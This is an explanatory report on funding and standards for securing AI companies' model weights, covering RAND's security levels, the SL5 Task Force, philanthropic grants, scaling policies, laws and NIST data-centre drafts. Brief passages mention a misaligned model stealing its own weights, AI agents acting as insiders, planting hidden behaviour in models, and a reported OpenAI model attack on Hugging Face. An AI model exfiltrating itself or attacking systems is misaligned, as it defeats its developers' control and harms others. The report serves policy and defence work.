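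The enclave builds on the defence that runs through RAND's levels. Nobody may write and run code there interactively, as researchers normally do. They prepare code elsewhere, and it must be tested and cryptographically signed before it enters. To stay under the limit on outgoing data, the company can process a model's answers inside the enclave and send out only the useful part. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and data that would exceed the limit has to be moved between facilities on encrypted disks. The Task Force concedes that this may rule out training a model across several sites.

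### What SL5 now protects

RAND had assumed that companies must keep their models online for customers. The Task Force instead designed its network mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research and uses its best model internally. The network has no outside connections, which removes the hardest conflict between security and business. But a company could not sell access to a model over the internet from it, so the draft offers little help to one that wants SL5 protection for a product already on sale.

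In other respects the draft is broader than RAND's study. It also covers research secrets, sabotage and availability, and it treats a misaligned AI model as a possible insider that might steal itself. The Task Force expects many of its defences against states to help against this threat too, though this version has none designed specifically for it. The Task Force assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend several years and up to $1 billion on the attack.

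Three parts of the plan depend on people whom AI companies don't control. Chip makers would have to build processors that keep their memory private even from the computer they are plugged into. Current chips fall short, and companies have to ask for such features before the design is final. For background checks, a private employer can copy the form the US government uses for security clearances but can't search the government's records. The draft also calls for screening all incoming data for material meant to corrupt a model, but Thiergart and colleagues say the best available methods don't work against a sophisticated attacker.

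The Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, not necessarily to have reached it by then. A company could then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. An undated web page, SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives three to six months and puts the number of participants at about 50, while the standard puts it at 100 on the technical side alone. The page is presumably older than the standard.

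Even the option of SL5 may come too late. The standard cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. If both are right and SL5 becomes available in 2029, the models it is meant to protect will have existed for a year or more without it. The SL5 Task Force thought this was likely unless something changed.

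### What a funder can do with a scale

Before 2023, someone asking for money to protect AI companies could describe the danger but had trouble saying what the money would achieve. With RAND's levels, an applicant can say that a defence belongs to SL4, that no suitable product exists, and that the grant would pay for a prototype. The two missing projects that Coefficient Giving described in 2025 fit this pattern well. The confidential-computing software would supply a defence that RAND lists under SL4, and the router software would support RAND's limits on outgoing data.

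Larger plans also use the scale. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and work that supports all of them. Like the Task Force, he wants the United States to have the option of SL5 in case it becomes strategically important. People can now organize a programme around SL5 as a goal, although in 2024 RAND's own experts disagreed about whether anyone could reach it.

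The shared vocabulary also helps a funder who knows little about security. Open Philanthropy had struggled to judge candidates for its own security post. A programme officer can now ask an applicant which attack a project addresses, which class of attacker it would stop, and which control it would help a company meet, and then have a specialist check the answers. This makes vague proposals easier to spot, though it doesn't show whether the applicant is capable.

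The levels are a cruder measure of progress. A company that meets 261 of the 262 SL3 controls may still lose its weights through the one it missed, so a funder can't assume that each control adds an equal amount of security. The steps between levels also differ enormously in cost and difficulty. An excellent grant might not move any company up a level, because other defences are still missing.

The scale is also of limited help in setting priorities, because RAND found more agreement about which defences belong at each level than about which matter most. The two exceptions were sound basic infrastructure and confidential computing, which many experts independently stressed. Companies can buy basic infrastructure for themselves, whereas confidential computing was promising but not ready for routine use in 2024, so it looks like the better candidate for charitable funding.

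The funder still has to decide which attackers to worry about. SL3 covers terrorists who could never afford to train a leading model, and a company could introduce RAND's controls against them in under a year. If the funder is worried about a state's top-priority operation, the useful grants are for chips, buildings and background checks that may not be ready until 2029.

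## The grants: who paid, how much, and for what kind of security

Open Philanthropy rarely paid for the defences on RAND's lists. Its grants that clearly concern protecting AI companies total about $670,000. Counting almost anything related to computer security brings the total to about $62 million. Most of the difference is gifts to RAND, funding for tests of how well AI models can hack, and funding for software that lets outsiders examine a model safely.

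### The grants, sorted

In the table, "Unclear" marks gifts that RAND's president could spend as he chose. "Secure access" means methods that let an outside auditor check a model without receiving its weights. These methods help lab security because the company doesn't create another copy of the weights that needs guarding.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Kind of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
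| Nov 2024 | University of Oxford | $264,666 | Securing advanced AI against cyber theft | Lab security |
| Jun 2025 | Conjecture | $223,134 | Four-week AI security bootcamp | Lab security (training) |
| – | Effective Altruism Israel | $139,228 | Developing security talent | Lab security (training) |
| Dec 2024 | Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | $42,807 | Cybersecurity bootcamp | Lab security (training) |
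| Apr 2023 | RAND | $5.5M | Policy training; research fund | Unclear |
| Oct 2023 | RAND | $10.5M | Policy training; research fund; graduate school; China centre | Unclear |
| Apr 2024 | RAND | $2.5M | Policy training; research fund | Unclear |
| 2024, probably Jul | RAND | $5M | Several initiatives | Unclear |
| Aug 2024 | RAND | $6M | Technology and Security Policy Center | Unclear |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5M | Same four uses as in October 2023 | Unclear |
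| Jul 2024 | Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Cyber benchmark | Cyber evaluation |
| Jul 2024 | New York University | $2,077,350 | Cyber benchmark | Cyber evaluation |
| – | University of Maryland | $1,721,079 | Cyber benchmark | Cyber evaluation |
| – | University of Illinois Foundation | $800,000 | Hacking benchmarks | Cyber evaluation |
| – | Straumli | $400,000 | Cyber benchmark | Cyber evaluation |
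| – | ETH Zürich | $130,000 | Benchmark of attacks on published defences | Cyber evaluation |
| Jun 2025 | UC Berkeley | $3,390,000 | Cyber benchmark | Cyber evaluation |
| – | Wavefront Security | $206,464 | Cheaper security services for nonprofits | Cyber defence |
| – | OpenMined (two grants) | $6M and $10.9M | Secure access to models | Secure access |
| – | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | $615,000 | Proofs for secure AI audits | Secure access |
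| Jul 2021 | Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | $25,000 | AI standards | Other |
| After Apr 2022 | Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | $200,000 | Risk management frameworks and standards | Other |
| – | Berryville Institute of Machine Learning | $150,000 | Research on attacks on machine learning | Other |
| Apr 2023 | Rethink Priorities | about $155,000 | AI governance, mainly hardware security features | Other |

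### A narrow total and a broad one

The Oxford grant is the clearest example of funding for lab security. Over two years, Open Philanthropy funded a project at the university on protecting advanced AI systems from cyber theft. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026) dates the grant to November 2024. But the project belongs to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, so it seems more likely to produce policy advice than a working defence.

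The other three grants in the narrow total paid for training. Good Ventures describes the course at Conjecture, an AI company, as teaching twenty people about securing advanced AI systems, which works out at about $11,000 each. Open Philanthropy mentions security skills more generally in its descriptions of the grants for Israel and the student bootcamp. Counting only grants whose descriptions mention securing AI systems reduces the narrow total from $670,000 to $488,000. None of the grants in the narrow total was for building a defence that an AI company could install.

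The total grows quickly as the definition loosens:

| What is counted | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford and the three training grants | $0.7M | $0.7M |
| Gifts to RAND | $32.0M | $32.7M |
| Cyber evaluation | $11.5M | $44.1M |
| Secure access | $17.5M | $61.6M |
| Cyber defence and other | $0.7M | $62.4M |

Nearly all the secure-access money went to OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for studying data and models without taking copies of them. The rest went to research on zero-knowledge proofs, which appears on a grants list from Open Philanthropy. A company can use such a proof to show that a statement about its model is true, for instance that it ran the test an auditor asked for, without revealing the model. If this work is counted as auditing rather than security, the broad total is about $45 million.

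Other grants could raise the total. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists an $8.3 million grant in June 2025 for an "AI Security and Stability Program" at the Center for a New American Security. The recipient is a national security think tank, so "security" here probably refers to relations between countries. Palisade Research received $2.1 million in general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)*, but Palisade studies deception and persuasion as well as hacking. Including both grants would bring the total to almost $73 million, but neither clearly protects model weights.

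The oldest grants in the table are small, but they show that Open Philanthropy was funding some security research before 2023. One went to the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity to help develop AI standards, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant* dates it to July 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning — Machine Learning Security Research* describes a plan to classify known attacks on machine learning and analyse the risks in how such systems are built. Open Philanthropy's AI team hoped this would advance machine learning security. This is security research, though it concerns weaknesses in the models more than intruders stealing from a company's network.

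### What did the RAND gifts buy?

More than half of the broad total went to RAND. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records the first gift, $5.5 million in April 2023. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* covers the $10.5 million that followed in October and lists a separate $5 million gift from 2024. That $5 million was probably the "July 2024 support" that Open Philanthropy mentioned in describing its $6 million gift for the Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* dates the $6 million gift to August. The remaining two gifts, of $2.5 million each, are in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. The table excludes a further $14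 million from Open Philanthropy because RAND's president, Jason Matheny, designated it for biosecurity.

Matheny could spend all six gifts at his discretion. His choices included a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies, and a fund for research on "emerging technology and security priorities". The fund's description is broad enough to include a study of stolen model weights, but none of the descriptions mentions weights, and the funding note in RAND's 2024 study doesn't name its donors.

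RAND published its study in May 2024, so the $13.5 million in gifts from that summer onward came too late to pay for it. That leaves at most $18.5 million that could have funded the study, of which $2.5 million arrived only a month before publication. The later gifts could still have supported RAND's subsequent work on security standards and training secrets.

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy listed RAND's threat modelling among its achievements, so some of its money presumably reached the study. The listing is weaker evidence of what it intended to fund in 2023. Muehlhauser recommended most of the gifts, and since he had co-written the 2019 post on stolen AI technology, he may well have hoped for work of this kind. But Open Philanthropy's stated reason for the first gift was Matheny's record on technology and security, including his time at the White House and at IARPA, a US intelligence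 research agency.

The funder had struggled to judge security experts, and this arrangement let it choose a person it trusted and leave him to choose the projects. But the grant descriptions don't show how much it spent on lab security. If a tenth of the RAND money went to protecting AI companies, the true figure would be about $3.9 million, almost six times the total for grants that plainly name lab security. If half did, it would be nearly $17 million.

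### Cyber evaluation had its own route to money

The spending on cyber evaluation is easier to trace. It came from Open Philanthropy's call for benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, to measure how close AI agents were to performing "consequential real-world tasks", rather than from a call for security work. Open Philanthropy thought existing benchmarks largely ignored the difficult, open-ended work that fills most professional jobs. Hacking was one such task, and a worrying one for a model to be good at.

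The call produced Open Philanthropy's grants to Stanford and New York University, and the awards to its Maryland grantee, Illinois and Straumli. Percy Liang led the Stanford project, and the grant probably paid for Cybench. New York University worked with a partner called New Foundry. The smallest award, Open Philanthropy's grant to ETH Zürich, was for testing whether AI agents can devise attacks that defeat defences published in academic papers.

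The terms for this work vary even within a single grant description. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* describes the benchmark's purpose as measuring "cyberoffense" capabilities in one line and "cybersecurity" capabilities in the next. Anyone who searched for "cybersecurity" and added up the grants would therefore count money for measuring offensive capabilities as money for defense.

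Funding for Berkeley's benchmark came later, through a call for better evaluations of what AI models can do. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*, the researchers have three years to build tests for the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from scouting a target to achieving the attacker's goal. If the tests show that models are good at finding a way into a network but bad at moving through it afterward, a security engineer might spend more on the first barrier, though the grant doesn't pay for such defenses.

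### How small is the lab security share?

The grants dated 2024 that clearly concern lab security total $307,000, or about 0.2% of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving says it committed that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Including all the RAND gifts and the two dated benchmark grants raises the share to about 11%. That figure is rough, because Coefficient Giving may have classed some of the RAND money as governance and left it out of the $168 million.

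Coefficient Giving's spending on technical research has grown much faster than anything visible in lab security. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its technical AI safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. The 2025 money went to more than 200 grants, which averaged under $800,000 each. The narrow total over all years roughly equals one grant of that average size.

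The amounts grew again in 2026. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion over the year. Its largest AI safety grant to date is $160 million, more than two and a half times the broad total, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving also mentions over $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI. Neither is a lab security organization, although Redwood's work on AI control, which aims to limit what an untrustworthy model can do, overlaps with the SL5 Task Force's concern about a model stealing its own weights. These are selected examples from a large portfolio, and the rest could include lab security grants.

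A small share may be reasonable, because AI companies pay for most of their own security, whereas few would pay an outside nonprofit to look for faults in their alignment methods. A funder could value both subjects equally and still give most of its money to the one with fewer other funders. The share measures how much charitable money reached lab security, not how much the work matters.

### What the funding calls asked for

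In early 2025, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* listed 21 research areas, none of which was about protecting an AI company's weights or network.

The first group of areas borrowed heavily from security. A "blue team" would try to make a model follow its rules very reliably, and a "red team" would look for cases in which it broke them. Applicants could also propose to plant hidden behaviour in a model and see whether standard methods removed it, or to erase a model's knowledge of hacking. Open Philanthropy's call would therefore fund work that applied the security mindset to models, but it left out the security of the computers holding them.

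Open Philanthropy had some reasonable grounds for leaving out lab security. The call was for machine learning research, and much of lab security consists of applying known methods. Open Philanthropy also said it would fund some work outside the 21 areas, and it directed people with other ideas to its calls on governance and on evaluating capabilities. But it said the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". A funder with few security specialists on its staff would probably leave lab security off such a list, however important it was.

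By June 2025, Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance proposals listed "cybersecurity for model weights" as an example of technical AI governance, alongside security standards for AI developers. The full *Request for Proposals* also suggested cybersecurity bug bounties, which are payments to people who find and report flaws. Someone who wanted to work on lab security could now point to a funding call that described the job, whereas the 2016 plan had no such description.

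The same call listed weight security only as one example within one of six subject areas, and it is not evidence that anyone received a grant for it. Coefficient Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026 and moved staff time toward finding gaps itself. It had typically preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year, so the Oxford project, at about $132,000 a year, would have been below its usual range.

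### Other payers

The AI Safety Fund, set up by AI companies and philanthropies, called for proposals on cybersecurity, on biosecurity, and on AI agents and synthetic content. The projects Longterm Wiki lists include a detector for dangerous proteins and automated tests of biological risks. Cybersecurity therefore received only part of the fund's roughly $10 million.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, comes closer to treating security as a priority in its own right. Its *Secure AI Grant* has four areas, and the first is security technologies, including automated red-teaming, cryptographic tools, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. The institute looks for approaches that will keep working as AI systems become more powerful. Yet the past examples in its *Request for Proposals* on security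 technologies vary widely. One tested models' hacking skills, another trained people to secure businesses' AI services, and a third studied how cryptography might protect models from misleading inputs, but none of the three would have made it harder to steal a leading company's model weights.

OpenAI has funded cyber defence since 2023. It suggested projects to applicants, including software that finds flaws in source code, sorts security alerts or automatically repairs vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) describes the aim as giving defenders the best AI models and supporting research. OpenAI might use some of the resulting tools on its own network, but the programme is meant for defenders in general.

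Open Philanthropy's clearest cyber defence grant had a much more modest purpose: it paid for Wavefront Security to offer cheaper services to nonprofits with high-impact charitable goals. In 2018, Open Philanthropy had begun looking for an expert to give its grantees similar help.

Two British government bodies also pay for work under the heading of security. The AI Security Institute invites research on cyberattacks, misuse and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. ARIA, which funds ambitious research, has a cybersecurity programme built on formal verification. ARIA reasons that attackers succeed by finding an input that puts a system into a state its designers didn't intend, so a proof that no such input exists would rule out the attack. The programme excludes attacks that trick staff, exploit misconfigured systems, come through suppliers or read secrets from a machine's physical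 behaviour, which ARIA says other defences must deal with. Many of the attacks in RAND's study are of these kinds, so an AI company would still need those other defences even with a perfect proof.

The SL5 Task Force's funding is harder to trace. The Task Force began at the Institute for Security and Technology. Open Philanthropy's list includes $240,597 for the Institute, but that money was for work on export controls for AI chips, not the SL5 standard. As with RAND, but on a smaller scale, knowing that a funder supports an organization doesn't tell us which of its projects the funder wanted.

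Donors outside Coefficient Giving have also supported work close to lab security. Longview, which directed more than $50 million in 2025, says it helped start the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms, chip features that could help people check or limit how the chips are used. The same secure hardware may also help protect model weights. Investors in companies such as Irregular fund security too, but they need a return, so they have the most reason to back products AI companies already want to buy.

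AI companies' own spending probably exceeds all of this. Suppose five companies each employ twenty security engineers, and each engineer costs $500,000 a year in total. Each year the companies would spend $50 million, most of the broad total, on staff alone. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how little a charity could add by paying for more of the same staff.

### Should charities pay for rich companies' security?

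The strongest case for charitable funding is that a company doesn't bear all the harm from a theft. Say a theft would cost the company $200 million and everyone else $1.8 billion, and a defence costing $10 million a year would cut the yearly chance of theft from 6% to 2%. The defence would save the company an average of only $8 million a year, so the company won't buy it. A grant of slightly more than $2 million a year would change that decision and save the public an average of $72 million a year, which is very good value.

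If the theft would instead cost the company $300 million, the defence would save it $12 million a year, and the company would have reason to buy it without help. The same $2 million grant would then only free $2 million of the company's money, which it might spend on training a more powerful model. A donor can't easily tell which situation it faces, because the company knows more about its own losses and has an incentive to say that it can't justify the expense.

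Regular grants could make this worse. A company that expects a charity to pay for the next defence may postpone buying it, and its competitors would notice. The grants may also be unfair. Coefficient Giving itself cites unprecedented revenue growth at the leading AI companies as a sign of how fast AI is advancing, and money spent protecting those companies' property can't go to researchers who have no product to sell. As Karnofsky's disclosure about his wife's equity showed, people close to a funder may also have a financial interest in the companies that benefit.

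Salaries are another difficulty. In his letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive says that some people the organization tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies, and that it won't match that pay. Open Philanthropy had run into the same problem in its 2018 search. A charity that tries to hire such people to work inside AI companies would be bidding against the companies it wants to help, and might raise salaries without increasing the supply of qualified people.

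These objections are much weaker against work that several companies can share. No company has much reason to pay for a security standard that its rivals can use for free, even if all of them would benefit from it. The same goes for a prototype that shows chip makers what to build. Training has a similar problem, because a company that teaches someone security may lose them to a competitor a year later. Companies could pool their money for this work, as they did in the AI Safety Fund, though that fund appears not to have funded lab security.

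Outside funding also makes it easier to publish unwelcome findings. A company's security team may know that the company's defences would fail against a state, but it has good reasons to keep quiet. RAND could say so about the industry in general without embarrassing an employer. RAND's independence had limits, since it relied on people from AI companies for much of its information, but a study those companies had commissioned would have been harder to trust.

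The grants in the table mostly fit the case for shared work. They went to universities, nonprofits and small companies, and none went to a leading AI developer to guard its own weights. The objection that charities are paying for rich companies' security therefore applies to very little of what Open Philanthropy is known to have funded. A fairer complaint is that it paid for reports, courses and tests while nobody was building some of the missing shared tools, such as software for confidential computing.

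The distinction between shared work and private protection also suggests that, before making a grant, a donor should ask how many companies could use the result. A company should normally pay for work that only it could use, but charitable money may be the quickest way to start work that many could use and none has offered to do. Before paying for a prototype, the donor might ask two or three companies to commit engineers to testing it, since a company that won't spare an engineer for a free tool is unlikely to install it later.

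## Company commitments, laws and government standards that require security

A company is more likely to lend engineers to a donor's prototype if it has already promised to protect its weights, or if a regulator may ask how it protects them. The first such promises came in July 2023, when seven AI companies told the Biden White House they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights, though nobody defined how much protection would be enough. That October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

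### Security as a condition of release

Anthropic went further on 19 September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* later described the principle as a set of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough, for instance at the biology needed to make a weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. The first of these steps, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), was meant to ensure that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and that a state could do so only at significant expense.

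OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. It rated models from low to critical in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. If a model reached "high", or OpenAI expected it to, the company would harden its security so that nobody could get around its safeguards by stealing the model. The April 2025 version requires adequate safeguards before release for models with high capability, and also during development for models with critical capability.

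These promises differed in how much security they required, depending on their wording. Nevo complained that OpenAI's framework didn't commit the company to any concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He also pointed out that Google DeepMind planned to protect models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties only to SL2, a security level that isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or dishonest employees.

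### The job in one clause

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 allowed the company to "deploy or store" a model if the model was still far from the dangerous capability levels, or if it had passed one and Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place.

Because this clause uses the word "store", a company needed the security even if it only kept a dangerous model on its own disks and never sold access to it. A model may also become dangerous during training, so the security work had to start well before anyone knew the test results.

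Suppose a company expects to cross the threshold in six months. It needs an engineer to find every copy of the weights, including checkpoints, the copies saved during training so that a run can restart after a failure. She has to move researchers off direct access to those files, build the restricted interface they will use instead, and arrange for a second person to approve anything sensitive. Then she has to persuade an outside tester that these controls work. Because the clause makes the release date depend on her work, she has a much stronger case for staff than if she were asking busy colleagues for a favour.

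Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. At a company of 2,000 people, that would be 100 to 200 jobs, more than the highest figure Zabel and Muehlhauser had called plausible for the entire field. Anthropic also expected to bring in well-regarded outside experts to try to break in. These are much the same scarce people Open Philanthropy had failed to attract in 2018, so this plan made their expertise more valuable and probably harder for a charity to afford.

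The clause allowed Anthropic to delay the safeguards if it could not implement them immediately after finding that a model needed them. In the meantime, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk to a level that Anthropic itself judged acceptable.

Anthropic could also change the standard. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed ASL-3 to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that process the model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. There may have been good technical reasons for the change, since dishonest insiders are very hard to stop. But a deadline puts much less pressure on a company that can change the requirements shortly before it has to meet them.

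### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced most of this structure. It separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone. The company's own part consists largely of a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its goals, and Risk Reports, with rules for outside review. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its rivals.

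This weakens the position of the engineer in the example. Under the old policy, she could tell her managers that the company had promised not to proceed until her work was finished. Now she can tell them only that the company will miss a published goal and may have to explain this in a report. That could still embarrass the company, and outside reviewers may add to the embarrassment. But managers can decide that embarrassment is better than a late release, whereas the earlier promise was supposed to leave them no choice.

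I think one could reasonably defend the change by arguing that the old promise was never credible. If Anthropic had stopped while its competitors continued, it might have lost its influence without making anyone safer, and its managers would have known this when they had to decide. Any company acting alone in the race described earlier faces the same difficulty. But this defence also implies that companies can't bind themselves and that someone else has to bind them.

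Revisions have also become frequent. Anthropic lists version 3.3 as effective 26 May 2026, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) followed on 8 July, less than five months after the rewrite.

### What the law requires

Three laws now impose security duties on the developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Security duty | Applies from | Enforced by | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
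| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers protecting unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer or modification | 1 January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
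| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, details how companies can meet the AI Act's requirement for "adequate cybersecurity". A company that signs the code must define a security goal that states which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The code also describes defences for unreleased weights, such as a register of every device and location that holds them, encryption, and confidential computing where appropriate. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same ends. Anthropic,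 OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that their security is adequate.

The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. This is reasonable if the danger of theft depends on what the thief could get without stealing. A company's duty to protect a model can therefore end when someone else releases the weights of a more capable one.

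In August 2026, the same month it gained the power to fine these companies, the Commission sent out requests for information about their security practices. A request is far less serious than a fine, but each company that receives one has to answer it, and giving the Commission false information is an offence. The requests may therefore help security chiefs get measures they have already asked for, such as a register of weights.

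California's law, by contrast, sets no minimum level of security. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue has to publish a framework describing how it approaches security, among other subjects, and the state can fine it for failing to follow that framework. A company can therefore comply by promising little and doing what it promised. It can also revise the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic maintains a separate compliance framework for California, so the law does not necessarily hold it to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

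California would not necessarily learn of a theft, because a developer has to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. A report made after a stolen model has hurt someone comes too late to be of much use. Under the stricter European code, signatories should report a serious breach within five days, including the copying of weights by an outsider or by the model itself. The difference matters because companies have not always reported breaches. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recounts that OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. California's rule would not have changed that decision, since nobody was hurt.

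New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. An Illinois law adds an audit requirement that California does not have. Audits suit security well because outsiders can test whether a defence works, whereas a published framework may describe one that doesn't.

The federal government has no comparable power over the companies. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November, would make reviews compulsory and assign them to the National Security Agency. The reviews would evaluate whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons,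 so a company could pass while guarding its model weights badly.

### A government standard for AI data centres

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. After consulting 21 experts, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had found that no such standard existed. It recommended that the Computer Security Division of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write one with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

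Ordinary security standards are poorly suited to these buildings. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another think tank, compared the most widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that trains leading models. According to FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), most security products watch the traffic entering and leaving a network, but during training most of the data moves between machines inside it, at volumes that may be too high to inspect. The standards also cover checkpoints too thinly, even though a thief who takes a late checkpoint has nearly the whole model. Stopping a training run to investigate an alarm wastes a lot of expensive computing time, so operators have a reason to let it continue. FAI recommended keeping the existing standards and adding AI-specific overlays, as the SL5 Task Force was already doing.

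In July 2026 NIST brought several of these efforts together at a two-day workshop. According to the programme (NIST, 2026), Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay, a RAND researcher presented the SL3 standard, and CAISI's Bennett Tomlinson described a framework for a government standard, all in the same session. The next day Luis Cosio, also from the SL5 project, presented an adaptation of the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle classified information. Amazon's cloud business, Cisco and Qualcomm sent speakers. None of the listed speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose model weights the standards are meant to protect.

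NIST opened its own draft to public comment on 27 July, five days after the workshop began. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It divides a data centre into computing, storage, access and management zones and describes the threats to each. The major threats include model theft and insiders. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders because the agents act on their own inside the network.

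Some of their advice would be familiar to the engineer with the chemical database, such as logging users' questions and the model's answers to spot someone asking enough questions to imitate the model. Other advice is specific to AI. Graphics chips, for example, may keep traces of one customer's data in memory after a task ends, and the next customer on the same chip could read them. Training one model across several data centres also lets attackers target the connections between the sites. The SL5 draft might forbid such training, but Guo and Tomlinson assume that operators will do it and have to protect it.

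The draft covers only the computing environment. NIST leaves the security of the building, its power and cooling, the suppliers and the staff to a related project. Guo and Tomlinson therefore mostly don't try to prevent attacks such as bribing a technician or tampering with a chip before delivery, though they describe them as threats.

No private company has to follow the draft. It is meant to prepare for later guidelines, so it is at least two steps from being a rule. Lawyers at Wiley Rein nevertheless advised clients to take it seriously, noting in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST publications often end up in government contracts. Federal contractors have to implement one such publication, the catalogue on which RAND based its SL3 standard. An AI company that wants to sell to the government might eventually have to implement the data-centre guidelines too.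 The penalty for failing would be the loss of a contract, as in the second of the four arrangements that Mitch and colleagues sketched.

### Who would do the checking?

CAISI co-wrote the draft and would be a natural candidate to test companies' defences, but its budget is small. FedScoop reported that it received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* shows that Congress allowed "up to" that amount, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million, perhaps because it counts money from other sources. IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do the work the AI Action Plan gave it to prepare for advanced AI.

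Congress has considered paying more. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising this to $100 million. In July he argued that the centre's work had become more urgent because an OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models. By late November, House Republicans hoped to pass a version with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 before the new Congress met in January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). Congress would still have to provide the authorized money in a separate vote.

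The centre has other problems. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that one director was fired within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the agency had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that politicians will soften its findings. The move would also give companies whose defences failed a test more people to complain to.

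Protection against states might cost far more than CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. In a proposal published by the Institute for Progress, Nevo calls for a national SL5 programme in which the White House would coordinate the defence, energy and commerce departments, the intelligence agencies and others over two or three years. They would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then build small prototypes that run models but don't train them from scratch. The last step would be full-scale centres, which the government would own and companies would help operate, as at the national laboratories. Nevo expects construction to cost tens of billions of dollars.

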